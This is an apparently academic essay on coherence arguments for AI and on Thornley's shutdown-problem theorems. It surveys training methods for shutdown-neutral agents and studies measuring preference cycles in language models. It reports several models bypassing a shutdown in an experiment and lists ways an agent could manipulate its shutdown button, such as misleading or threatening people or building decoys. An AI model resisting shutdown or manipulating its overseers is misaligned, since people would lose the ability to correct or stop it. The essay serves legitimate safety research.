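Adam Bales treats the coherence argument as a prediction from the start. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers AI systems that are at least roughly as capable as people across scientific, economic, political and other cognitive tasks. He divides the case for modelling them as expected-utility maximisers into three premises:

- *Exploitability:* for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
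- *Avoidance:* these AI systems won't be exploitable in this way.
- *Informativeness:* knowing that they act as if they maximised expected utility helps us predict what they will do.

He defines a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another when offered both, because he wants to predict what the systems do. He takes no position on whether they have mental states or calculate utilities. He rejects all three premises.

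Exploitability fails because of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would never give up the one bar for a gamble between two bars and death, however small the chance of death. If the agent would pay a penny to have two bars rather than one, then it prefers two bars less a penny to one bar, and it prefers one bar to any such gamble. By transitivity, it will pay a penny to get two bars for certain rather than the gamble, whether the chance of death is one in ten or one in a billion.

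The loss isn't guaranteed, though paying may look foolish. The agent pays to remove a real risk of death, which it regards as far worse. Gustafsson likewise says his own argument for continuity is only almost a money-pump argument. In any case, Bales doubts that advanced AI would avoid such payments. A system built to promote wellbeing might give infinite weight to infinite suffering, and pay a fixed price to reduce any chance of it. This needn't make it easy to exploit. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

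The case for avoidance is that people will work hard to make AI competent, keep the systems that perform best, and use AI to improve them further. Since being exploitable makes a system less competent, this process should remove exploitability. Bales accepts that there will be some pressure in this direction but doubts that it will remove every violation. Company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce the cyclic preferences that Condorcet described. Either those cycles do little harm in practice or majority voting has advantages that make up for them.

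Part of his reasoning is that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. A violation does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it, and can supply the goods. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose money to a fraudster, or to an investor who understands the market better. The effort of removing violations might be better spent teaching the system about finance.

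Immunity can also be undesirable from the system's own point of view. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. To remove the cycle, it gives the successor a preference for A over C. The successor will then pay to get A rather than C, and the original system, which prefers C, will see this as paying to make things worse. Grace had questioned whether an incoherent agent should reform by its own standards, and in this example the agent has a definite reason not to.

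Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He doesn't measure either, and the balance could differ between systems, so his argument casts doubt on the premise but doesn't refute it. He thinks a weaker claim may still be true, namely that development will push AI to avoid exploitation in the situations it is most likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

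He argues against informativeness using Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function. He argues that to make predictions, we need independent grounds for limiting the utility functions we attribute to AI, such as evidence that these functions will be simple.

His objections to avoidance and informativeness apply to different versions of the argument. If whole histories count as options, no system is exploitable, so avoidance is trivially true. If we describe the options more coarsely, the claim that a system maximises expected utility is informative, but avoidance might be false. A defender of the coherence argument has to support both premises using the same description of the options.

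### Completeness when the agent must choose

In a footnote, Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that an exploitation argument for the axiom succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how AI behaves. He takes Thornley to be asking whether AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales doesn't develop the point, but his behavioural reading suggests one reason for his suspicion. An agent with a gap in its preferences still does something when it has to choose, and what it does on any one occasion looks like preference or indifference.

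But if this is the reason, completeness doesn't need an exploitation argument. Suppose X ≽ Y means that the agent would take X at least some of the time if it had to take X or Y. Completeness then holds automatically, just as it does when preferences are patterns in choice. It holds for the collector, for someone who decides everything by tossing a coin, and for Shah's twitching robot if we count whichever option its twitches select. It holds without any training or competition, so we learn nothing about an advanced machine by learning that its preferences are complete in this sense.

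The collector's gap reappears when she has no earlier refusals to remember and must take one item from each pair.

| Pair | What she takes | Relation, on this definition |
|---|---|---|
| Egg (A) or album (B) | Sometimes one, sometimes the other | A ∼ B |
| Album (B) or egg less a dollar (A−) | Sometimes one, sometimes the other | B ∼ A− |
| Egg (A) or egg less a dollar (A−) | Always the egg | A ≻ A− |

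She now satisfies completeness but violates transitivity, because A− ≽ B and B ≽ A hold while A− ≽ A doesn't. No utility function fits her choices, as was also true when we said she had a gap. Gustafsson notes that a version of the money pump he uses against gaps also works against someone who stays indifferent when one option gets slightly worse. She can block this version with the same policy. Someone who makes completeness true by definition therefore still needs an argument for transitivity to rule out the agents that completeness was supposed to exclude.

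If she always takes the egg when she has no preference, her forced choices may fit a complete and transitive ranking, because they will look like the choices of someone who values the egg more. To find out whether she has a gap in her preferences, an experimenter has to let her keep what she holds. Suppose she keeps whichever one she has, the egg or the album, even when the experimenter adds a dollar to the other. If she ranked the egg at least as high as the album, regardless of which she held, she would have given up the album for the egg and a dollar. If she ranked the album at least as high, she would have given up the egg for the album and a dollar. She refuses both swaps, so her behaviour can count against completeness.

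## What each reading implies about a trained agent

The axioms could matter a great deal to whether people will be able to switch an AI system off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves theorems which suggest that such an agent is hard to design. Transitivity and completeness are among the premises, so what the theorems imply about a real machine depends on how we read those axioms.

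### Two theorems about a shutdown button

Suppose an agent expects people to press its shutdown button with probability ½ if it doesn't interfere. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to 1/10, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to 9/10. Its action affects nothing else. Let U be the lottery it expects if it keeps running, and P the lottery it expects if it shuts down.

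According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers U to P will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers P to U will reliably try to cause it, if the agent meets six conditions:

- *Option set independence:* its ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- *Backward induction:* it predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and uses this to work out which lottery the action gives it.
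- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation:* it is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did about the button. (A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions.)
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:* if it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't care how a larger lottery divides probability between them.
- *Transitivity.*
- *Better chances:* it prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, and otherwise Y, to a lower chance of X, and otherwise Y.

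Take an agent that prefers U to P. It works out that its chance of U is 9/10 if it prevents the pressing, ½ if it leaves the button alone and 1/10 if it causes the pressing. By better chances, it likes preventing most. (Strictly, the U that follows preventing isn't the same lottery as the U that follows leaving the button alone, because the agent's past actions differ. The two indifference conditions and transitivity allow us to ignore this.)

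So far we know only what the agent prefers. To reach a conclusion about what it does, Thornley also assumes that an agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available action. He states this when he sets up the framework rather than in his list of conditions, but the theorem depends on it as much as on those conditions.

The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have a preference between U and P. It assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness. Suppose an agent lacks a preference between X and Y. According to the theorem, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. The proof is short:

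1. By completeness, the agent has no preferential gaps, so X ∼ Y.
2. Let X⁺ be an option it prefers to X. Then X⁺ ≽ X and X ≽ Y, so X⁺ ≽ Y by transitivity.
3. Suppose that Y ≽ X⁺ as well. Since X ≽ Y, transitivity gives X ≽ X⁺, which contradicts X⁺ ≻ X. So Y ≽ X⁺ is false, and X⁺ ≻ Y.
4. Let X⁻ be an option it likes less than X. Then Y ≽ X and X ≽ X⁻, so Y ≽ X⁻. If X⁻ ≽ Y were also true, X⁻ ≽ X would follow, which is again a contradiction. So Y ≻ X⁻.

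Exchanging the names X and Y proves the other half.

Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent trained to discover facts. It can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short trajectory, which ends in early shutdown, or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least among trajectories of the same length. Suppose it lacks a preference between the short trajectory with 3 facts and the long one with 2. By the theorem, it prefers a long trajectory with 3, 4 or 5 facts to that short one, and prefers that short one to a long trajectory with 0 or 1. The agent can therefore lack a preference between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory, which means at most 6 of the 36 possible short-long pairs.

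For example, an agent that cares only about the number of facts has six ties, prefers the long trajectory in 15 pairs, and prefers the short one in the other 15. By the First Theorem, if the agent prefers one of two trajectories and pressing the button decides which it gets, it will try to prevent or cause the pressing. Thornley admits that real agents won't have such tidy preferences, but argues that any agent with many preferences among trajectories of the same length will also have many between trajectories of different lengths.

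His Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to influence the button. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down right after the first 50 and running for one more step in which it discovers nothing. By transitivity, it would give up the 50 facts to stay on and discover the 101. More patient agents would give up more, and an agent with little patience isn't much use.

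### Constructive decision theory

Thornley presents these results as constructive decision theory, not as a forecast that machines will resist shutdown. This third branch of decision theory, alongside the descriptive and normative ones, studies how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. To be sure that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button, we must be sure that it violates at least one condition of the theorems. So he asks of each condition whether we could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would help.

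| Condition | Could a useful agent violate it? | Would that protect the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | Hardly. It wouldn't think even one step ahead. | Not considered |
| Better chances | Hardly. The condition seems necessary for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. | Not considered |
| Transitivity; indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Perhaps | It is hard to see how. |
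| Option set independence | Perhaps, with a utility function that adjusts itself to keep the agent indifferent to the pressing | In some respects, but earlier work found others in which such agents fail. |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | Yes, by training it to dislike manipulation | Not reliably. The dislike could be too narrow or too weak. |
| Completeness | Left for later work | Left for later work |

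The second column of the table makes sense only if an agent can have preferences and still violate the conditions. Like the empirical reading, Constructive decision theory therefore treats the axioms as properties that a system may have or lack, and it adds that engineers may be able to choose which ones it has. If transitivity were part of what preference is, an engineer could still train an agent to choose in cycles, but we couldn't describe the agent as having intransitive preferences.

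### If transitivity is part of the meaning

On the conceptual reading, the steps in these proofs that rely on transitivity need no evidence, because every agent with preferences has transitive ones. We can still doubt whether a particular machine has preferences. Thornley tells readers who dislike talk of machines "wanting" things to imagine a machine that acts as if it wants things, as the game-playing program MuZero acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent. A defender of the conceptual reading can agree, provided that acting as if one had preferences includes choosing transitively. But then we have to look at the machine's choices before we can apply the theorems to it.

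Suppose a fact-finding machine reliably takes a long trajectory with 5 facts over a long one with 3, and reliably takes a short one with 3 over the long one with 5. But it may take either when offered the long and short trajectories with 3 facts each. On the conceptual reading, these choices don't all reveal preferences or indifference. This reading protects the theorem from refutation but makes it useless for predicting what this machine will do when it has access to its button. Davidson's version gives even less certainty, because he required only that an agent's attitudes be coherent on the whole, so any one triple of options could be an exception.

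The bridge assumption is also open to doubt, because a machine with perfectly transitive preferences might not always act on them. For example, a language model normally picks its words at random according to probabilities it has computed, so it can occasionally pick an option it gave a low probability. An agent might similarly leave the button alone even though it prefers to stay on, or tamper with it even though it prefers not to.

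It is tempting to combine the certainty of the conceptual reading with a conclusion about behaviour:

1. Anything that has preferences has transitive ones, because that is part of what "preference" means.
2. This system has preferences, because it reliably chooses some options over others.
3. So the choices it reliably makes are transitive.

This argument is invalid because "preference" changes meaning. In the second line it means a disposition to choose, and dispositions can form a cycle. A programmer could write three rules that make a machine always take A over B, B over C, and C over A. This machine satisfies the second line, yet the conclusion is false. If we keep the meaning from the first line, reliable choice isn't enough to establish that the machine has preferences. We would also have to check its choices for cycles, and their absence is what the argument was supposed to prove.

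Either premise can be made true by definition. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preference through choice, so that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y. On this definition, an agent never picks the option it disprefers from a pair, but whether its preferences are transitive can still be tested. We could instead reserve "preference" for transitive patterns, which would make transitivity true by definition. If we did both, the claim that a system has preferences would include the claim that its reliable choices contain no cycles, and we would need evidence for that. Thornley avoids the fallacy because he lists transitivity as a condition that an agent might fail to meet.

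### How probable the conditions are together

On the empirical reading, each condition has some probability of holding for a given machine, and the relevant probability is that they all hold. Thornley points out in a note that our confidence that an agent won't try to manipulate its button can't be higher than our confidence that it violates at least one condition.

The first two theorems have seven conditions between them, and the bridge assumption makes eight. Suppose we give each a probability of 0.9. If they are independent, all eight hold with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. That probability could be as high as 0.9 if the conditions always fail together, or as low as 0.2 if no two ever fail together. So someone could find every premise very plausible and still have little confidence in the conclusion. If a condition fails, the theorems no longer apply, but the machine may still manipulate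 the button, so the remaining probability isn't the probability that the machine is safe.

Assigning a single probability to transitivity is also difficult. Thornley's condition covers all lotteries, and a trained system is unlikely to satisfy it without exception. But the proofs apply it only to particular triples of options, so it is more useful to estimate how often transitivity fails for those triples.

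Such failures can add up. Suppose we know that an agent prefers each of ten options to the next, so that X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ X₁₀, and we want to infer that it prefers X₁ to X₁₀. We infer X₁ ≻ X₃ from the triple X₁, X₂, X₃, then X₁ ≻ X₄ from the triple X₁, X₃, X₄, and so on through eight triples, ending with X₁, X₉, X₁₀. Suppose, for illustration, that each triple fails with probability 0.05. The probability that at least one fails is then at most 8 × 0.05 = 0.40, so we can guarantee only that X₁ ≻ X₁₀ holds with probability at least 0.60.

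If the failures are independent, the probability that all eight triples hold is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The agent might still prefer X₁ to X₁₀ if one of the intermediate steps failed, so this figure isn't a forecast of that preference. On the strong version of the conceptual reading, which allows no cycles at all, the probability would be 1. But the nine initial preferences would then be harder to establish, because each would have to belong to a transitive pattern.

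The shutdown argument depends less on long chains. The fact-finder that cares only about the number of facts has 30 preferences between different lengths. Each follows from one tie and one preference within a length, so each needs only one triple. With the same failure rate, the probability that all 30 triples hold would be about 0.21 if they were independent, and it could be lower if they weren't. But on average only 1.5 of the 30 would fail. Failures at this rate cast doubt on the exact claim that the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs, but not on the claim that it has many preferences between different lengths, which is the claim that makes Thornley's theorem worrying.

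### From a norm to a trained agent

If transitivity is a norm, the theorems describe what a rational agent will do. As with the money pumps, we can apply them to a trained machine only if we also assume that training produces agents that are rational in the relevant ways.

Thornley mostly appeals to usefulness instead of rationality. Developers want useful agents, and an agent that can't look one step ahead isn't useful. This is a reasonable argument for expecting trained agents to satisfy Backward Induction and Better Chances. It doesn't work for Transitivity, because Thornley thinks we could perhaps train useful agents that violate it. One could defend the missing premise by appealing to the pressure from exploitation that Omohundro and Grace described, but then the argument depends on how strong that pressure is.

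Decision theorists disagree about whether rationality requires complete preferences. Many think a rational agent can have preferential gaps, so even a perfectly rational machine might not satisfy the conditions of the Second Theorem. Developers may also want a machine to violate a norm of rationality. If rationality did require completeness, and complete preferences made machines hard to switch off, developers would have a reason to build machines that aren't fully rational.

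### Premises about requests to shut down

One can doubt the theorems without doubting the coherence axioms. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) mentions that some philosophers reject transitivity, backward induction and option set independence, but he doesn't challenge these principles himself. He mainly disputes indifference to attempted button manipulation.

Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. Its preference depends on whether anyone has made a request. In Thornley's set-up nobody asks the agent to shut down before it acts, so Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a person may do so. He argues that a request could change two things:

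- *The agent's beliefs.* A request is a sign that something bad may happen if the agent keeps running. An agent that wants to avoid catastrophe might now prefer P to U. It would still satisfy Thornley's conditions, but they would lead it to help with the shutdown.
- *The trajectories it compares.* One trajectory now includes a request and an attempt to block it, and another includes the same request and compliance. An agent that cares about what people want won't be indifferent between these, even if they lead to the same results. It therefore violates the indifference condition, and the First Theorem doesn't apply.

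Thornley considers training an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button, but points out that there are many ways to manipulate it. The agent could mislead people, threaten them, build a decoy button or get another agent to act for it. An agent trained against some of these might not avoid the rest, and it might manipulate the button despite its dislike if it had enough to gain. Thorstad replies that we need to train this specific dislike only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argues that it would be hard to make agents that always do what we want, but an agent can fall short of that and still stop when someone urgently asks it to.

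Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish how much a machine will care about requests, but he doesn't establish it either. His examples are of agents that already care about human wishes or welfare. This disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted transitivity as a conceptual truth, because it is about what the machine wants.

### Training an agent to have gaps

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley later took up the option he had left open and proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent would have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact-finder would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both trajectories are short or both are long, but would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs that mix lengths. This doesn't violate transitivity, because no preference connects the two lengths.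 The agent can also avoid the money pump against incomplete preferences by remembering what it has turned down.

The training method relies on the behavioural definition of preference. An agent lacks a preference between X and Y if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. To get this behaviour, the experimenters place an agent in the same situation many times and reduce its reward for repeating a trajectory length. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in round i is

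λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two trajectory lengths. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. Each coin is the most valuable available for its length, so c/m is 1. If the agent chose the long trajectory in the first round, choosing it again in the second multiplies its reward by 0.9^½, or about 0.95. Switching to the short one multiplies it by 0.9^(−½), or about 1.05. Alternating would earn the most reward, but the experimenters prevent the agent from remembering its earlier choices. It therefore does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting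 the most valuable coin it can reach either way.

Thornley and colleagues first tried this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents moving around a small grid. Cullen and colleagues extended it to agents based on neural networks and to language models. They measure neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p. With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The network-based agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality on grids not used in their training.

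An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt offered a better and a worse short trajectory, and a better and a worse long one. Before training, Qwen gave the long trajectories an average probability of 0.995, and Llama gave them 0.789. Afterwards the averages were 0.487 and 0.502, on kinds of task not included in training. Both models almost never chose the worse trajectory of either length.

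Choosing evenly between lengths doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave a shutdown button alone, because most actions in the wider world only change the probability of an early shutdown. Cullen and colleagues rely on Thornley's proof that these preferences, together with some other conditions, imply a principle for lotteries. If two lotteries give some chance to exactly the same lengths, the agent adds up the expected utility it would get given each length, ignoring how likely that length is, and always chooses the lottery with the higher total.

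Here is an invented example.

| Action | Short trajectory | Long trajectory | Expected score | Total the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 50% chance, score 4 | 50% chance, score 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 10% chance, score 3 | 90% chance, score 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would give up some score to get the delay, but one that followed the principle wouldn't, because it would score less whichever length it got.

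The researchers trained the language models only on choices without chance, but tested them on 500 prompts with this structure. Qwen's average probability of choosing to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 after training, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most probable choice fell from 59 per cent to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama.

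This is encouraging evidence that the training carries over to a new kind of choice, but the principle requires a probability of zero, and the models' probabilities are still well above that. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for both lengths, so it may have learned a general aversion to influencing shutdown instead of the principle, though Qwen did favour influencing shutdown in those cases. Both models are small, and the test consisted of written multiple-choice questions. The researchers list more complex agents and environments as future work.

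Thorstad objects that the training makes agents less useful. In the example with two coins, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while one that delays it half the time collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Both agents get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a trajectory of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that agents that follow the principle for lotteries can be useful in that sense too, but the researchers haven't yet tested this. The loss Thorstad describes occurs when an agent can determine the trajectory's length with certainty. When every action leaves some chance of every length, the size of the loss would depend on the task.

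### Which preferences to attribute

Anyone applying any of these results must decide what preferences a machine has, and the same behaviour often fits several sets of preferences. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and continued to further problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

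These models may have preferred to stay on, or they may have put the experimenters' instruction to finish the problems first. When a prompt told them to comply with shutdown, GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to zero and o3's to 2 per cent, though Grok 4's was still 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply, which suggests that the instructions had been unclear, at least for those models. As Davidson pointed out, a choice fits many combinations of belief and desire, and the researchers dealt with this problem as Suppes recommended, by changing the experiment.

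More experiments don't always settle the matter. Suppose a trained fact-finder can choose among a short trajectory with 5 facts, a short one with 4, and a long one with 3. It takes the short one with 5 half the time and the long one half the time, and never takes the short one with 4. If it can choose only between the short one with 4 and the long one with 3, it takes each half the time. There are at least three ways to describe its preferences:

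- It has preferential gaps between short and long trajectories, and takes any option to which it prefers no other. It violates completeness.
- It ranks X at least as high as Y whenever it would sometimes take X from the pair. Its preferences are then complete, but it violates transitivity, as the collector did with the egg and the album.
- It scores each option as a fraction of the best on offer for the same length, much as the reward in training does, and is indifferent between options with equal scores. With all three options on offer, it prefers the long one to the short one with 4. With only those two, it is indifferent. It violates option set independence.

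All three descriptions fit the machine's choices among trajectories without chance, however many we observe. Anyone who thinks completeness and transitivity are part of what preference is has to adopt the last description or deny that the machine has preferences between trajectories of different lengths. Either way, the machine fails a condition of the Second Theorem, so an engineer who wants to avoid that theorem's conclusion doesn't need to choose between the descriptions. To predict what the machine will do about its button, she needs to know how it chooses between lotteries, and none of the descriptions settles that without a further assumption about how it deals with chance.

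## Measurements on language models, 2025 and 2026

Thornley's fact-finder is imaginary, but since early 2025 researchers have tested real language models for cycles. A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program then picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the program takes the most probable token, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. The same question can therefore get different answers, as it does with people. Researchers have borrowed many of their methods from psychology.

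### Two studies from February 2025

Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Five were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to talk to users and follow instructions. Each prompt described two gambles and ended with "I choose Gamble", and the model supplied one token. The researchers used five sets of gambles, both orders of every pair, six formats (such as probabilities written as 7/24 or 29.17%, and payoffs with or without a dollar sign) and ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all.

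For each model, set and format, they calculated two Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One tested weak stochastic transitivity and the other tested the mixture model, each against a hypothesis that allowed any choice probabilities. They counted a violation when the unrestricted hypothesis predicted the data more than about three times as well. This happened in only 11 of 600 comparisons, ten of them for the mixture model. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions.

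Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the answers more variable. The evidence for this is thin, because one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, produced seven of the 11 violations, and six of the 11 occurred in one format, which used percentages and dollar signs.

Passing the test doesn't show much either, because a model that chose at random would pick each gamble half the time, which satisfies both conditions. Before the researchers limited answers to one token, the base version of Llama 3 8B responded to one prompt by choosing Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then neither, and then wrote that it couldn't choose.

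In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They measured incoherence as the probability that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle. They reported that this probability falls as models become more capable, a trend Omohundro would have expected. They also reported that a utility function could represent the models' preferences.

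### Capability and reasoning

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested the same claim with choices that the models had to act on. One experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, most of them real questions from the website Quora. A model might have to choose between explaining a concept and giving relationship advice, and then write the answer. The researchers gave each of 20 models 900 pairs of questions in random order, at temperature 1. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, which ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

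More capable models tended to have fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues left out the six with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, and with 14 models a correlation of that size could be due to chance. In a second experiment, on 720 pairs of professional tasks, the correlation without strongly biased models was only −0.25.

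Wang and colleagues prefer the result for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from inconsistent values. That is reasonable if the aim is to count cycles, but the cause matters for prediction. If a model favours the first option, an observer can predict its choice from the order, and a user can cancel the bias by asking twice with the order swapped.

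Fewer cycles also don't have to mean that a model's ranking has changed. Suppose a model always ranks X above Y above Z, but picks the better of any two options only with probability q. Its three choices form a cycle with probability

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

Suppose a model ranks three options and, in each pairwise choice, independently picks the higher-ranked one with probability q. If q rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the rate of cycles falls from 21 per cent to just under 5 per cent, though the ranking is the same. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models also had stronger preferences, which could explain at least part of the decline in cycles as capability increases.

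Reasoning may explain another part of the correlation. The six least capable models in the sample didn't write out a chain of reasoning before answering, while 11 of the other 14 did so always or when the question seemed to need it. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that reasoned before deciding scored consistently higher than models that didn't, across families and sizes.

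The reasoning models tended to calculate expected values. For example, a model offered either $5 for certain or a 10 per cent chance of $100 may work out that the gamble is worth $10 on average, and take it. A model that always chooses this way satisfies transitivity and independence as a by-product, because it ranks options by their average value. Its consistency is therefore little evidence about choices that involve no arithmetic. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't make preferences stable. When Tak and colleagues prompted a small reasoning model to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds, yet emotional prompts lowered its score on the axioms only slightly.

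### Ladders of statements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found in *Incoherent Values?* that reasoning usually helped with ordinary statements too, but found no growth in coherence with scale. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a "ladder" of seven steps. In an invented example, the bottom step is a charity teaching a child to recognise letters, and the top step is the charity teaching the child to read novels.

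They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by another model. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each, with 10 comparisons in each order. This took about 420,000 questions per model, at temperature 0.

If a model prefers the novels to the letters, it should choose the novels over a new playground at least as often as it chooses the letters over the playground. So against any one statement, the win rate should never fall from one step to the next. This is closely related to the triangle inequality. Suppose steps 4 and 5 beat the playground with probabilities p₄ and p₅, and the model always chooses step 5 over step 4. The inequality then requires

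1 + p₄ − p₅ ≤ 1,

so p₅ can't be smaller than p₄.

Each model produced 3,000 curves, one for each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement. On average across 16 configurations, models chose the higher step in 97.3 per cent of direct comparisons, but only 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell. The table gives the percentage of curves that never fell for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

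| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Five of the six models did better with reasoning, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both columns. Even Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model in Wang and colleagues' sample, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning.

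The measure is too strict because one small dip is enough to fail a curve that otherwise rises steadily. It is also too lenient because a flat curve passes, so a model whose choices didn't depend on the steps would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also unusually flat curves, so the table doesn't reliably rank the models by coherence. It is still good evidence that capable models make inconsistent choices. If a model nearly always picks the higher of two steps when it sees both, it shouldn't pick the higher step less often than the lower one when each is paired with a third statement.

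Pass rates also varied widely by subject. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 93 per cent of curves about life and species but only 43 per cent of those about religion. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 56 to 90 per cent for life and species, and from 7 to 10 per cent for religion.

These results don't contradict the decline in cycles that Wang and colleagues found. A model can rank very different questions consistently and still contradict itself about statements that differ slightly. The evidence so far indicates that more capable models have fewer cycles for some kinds of options, but not that they are more coherent in general. None of these researchers varied how much a model could lose through incoherence, so they haven't tested whether exploitation produces coherence.

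### Portfolios and moral wrongs

Models do best when each option comes with numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, all without reasoning, to choose between investment portfolios. The prompts gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies.

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token before converting the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster treat the logits for the labels "A" and "B" as reflecting the utilities of the two portfolios. Where a company hides these scores, they estimated them from repeated choices. They then fitted the formula

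V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. For example, suppose A returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and B returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Then V is 0.05 − 0.0125β for A and 0.12 − 0.0544β for B, so a model prefers A if its β is above about 1.67. They found that all twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees.

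The transitivity tests compared three portfolios in pairs, with a separate prompt for each pair because scores within a single prompt always form a ranking. The models' choices were transitive in all or nearly all cases. The models were less consistent when the options were presented differently. Moving a portfolio to another position could change its score, and adding a third portfolio that was worse than the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of them to the other. The order of preference usually stayed the same, except when the model was nearly indifferent. So of the conditions in Thornley's First Theorem, these models may satisfy option set independence less reliably than transitivity.

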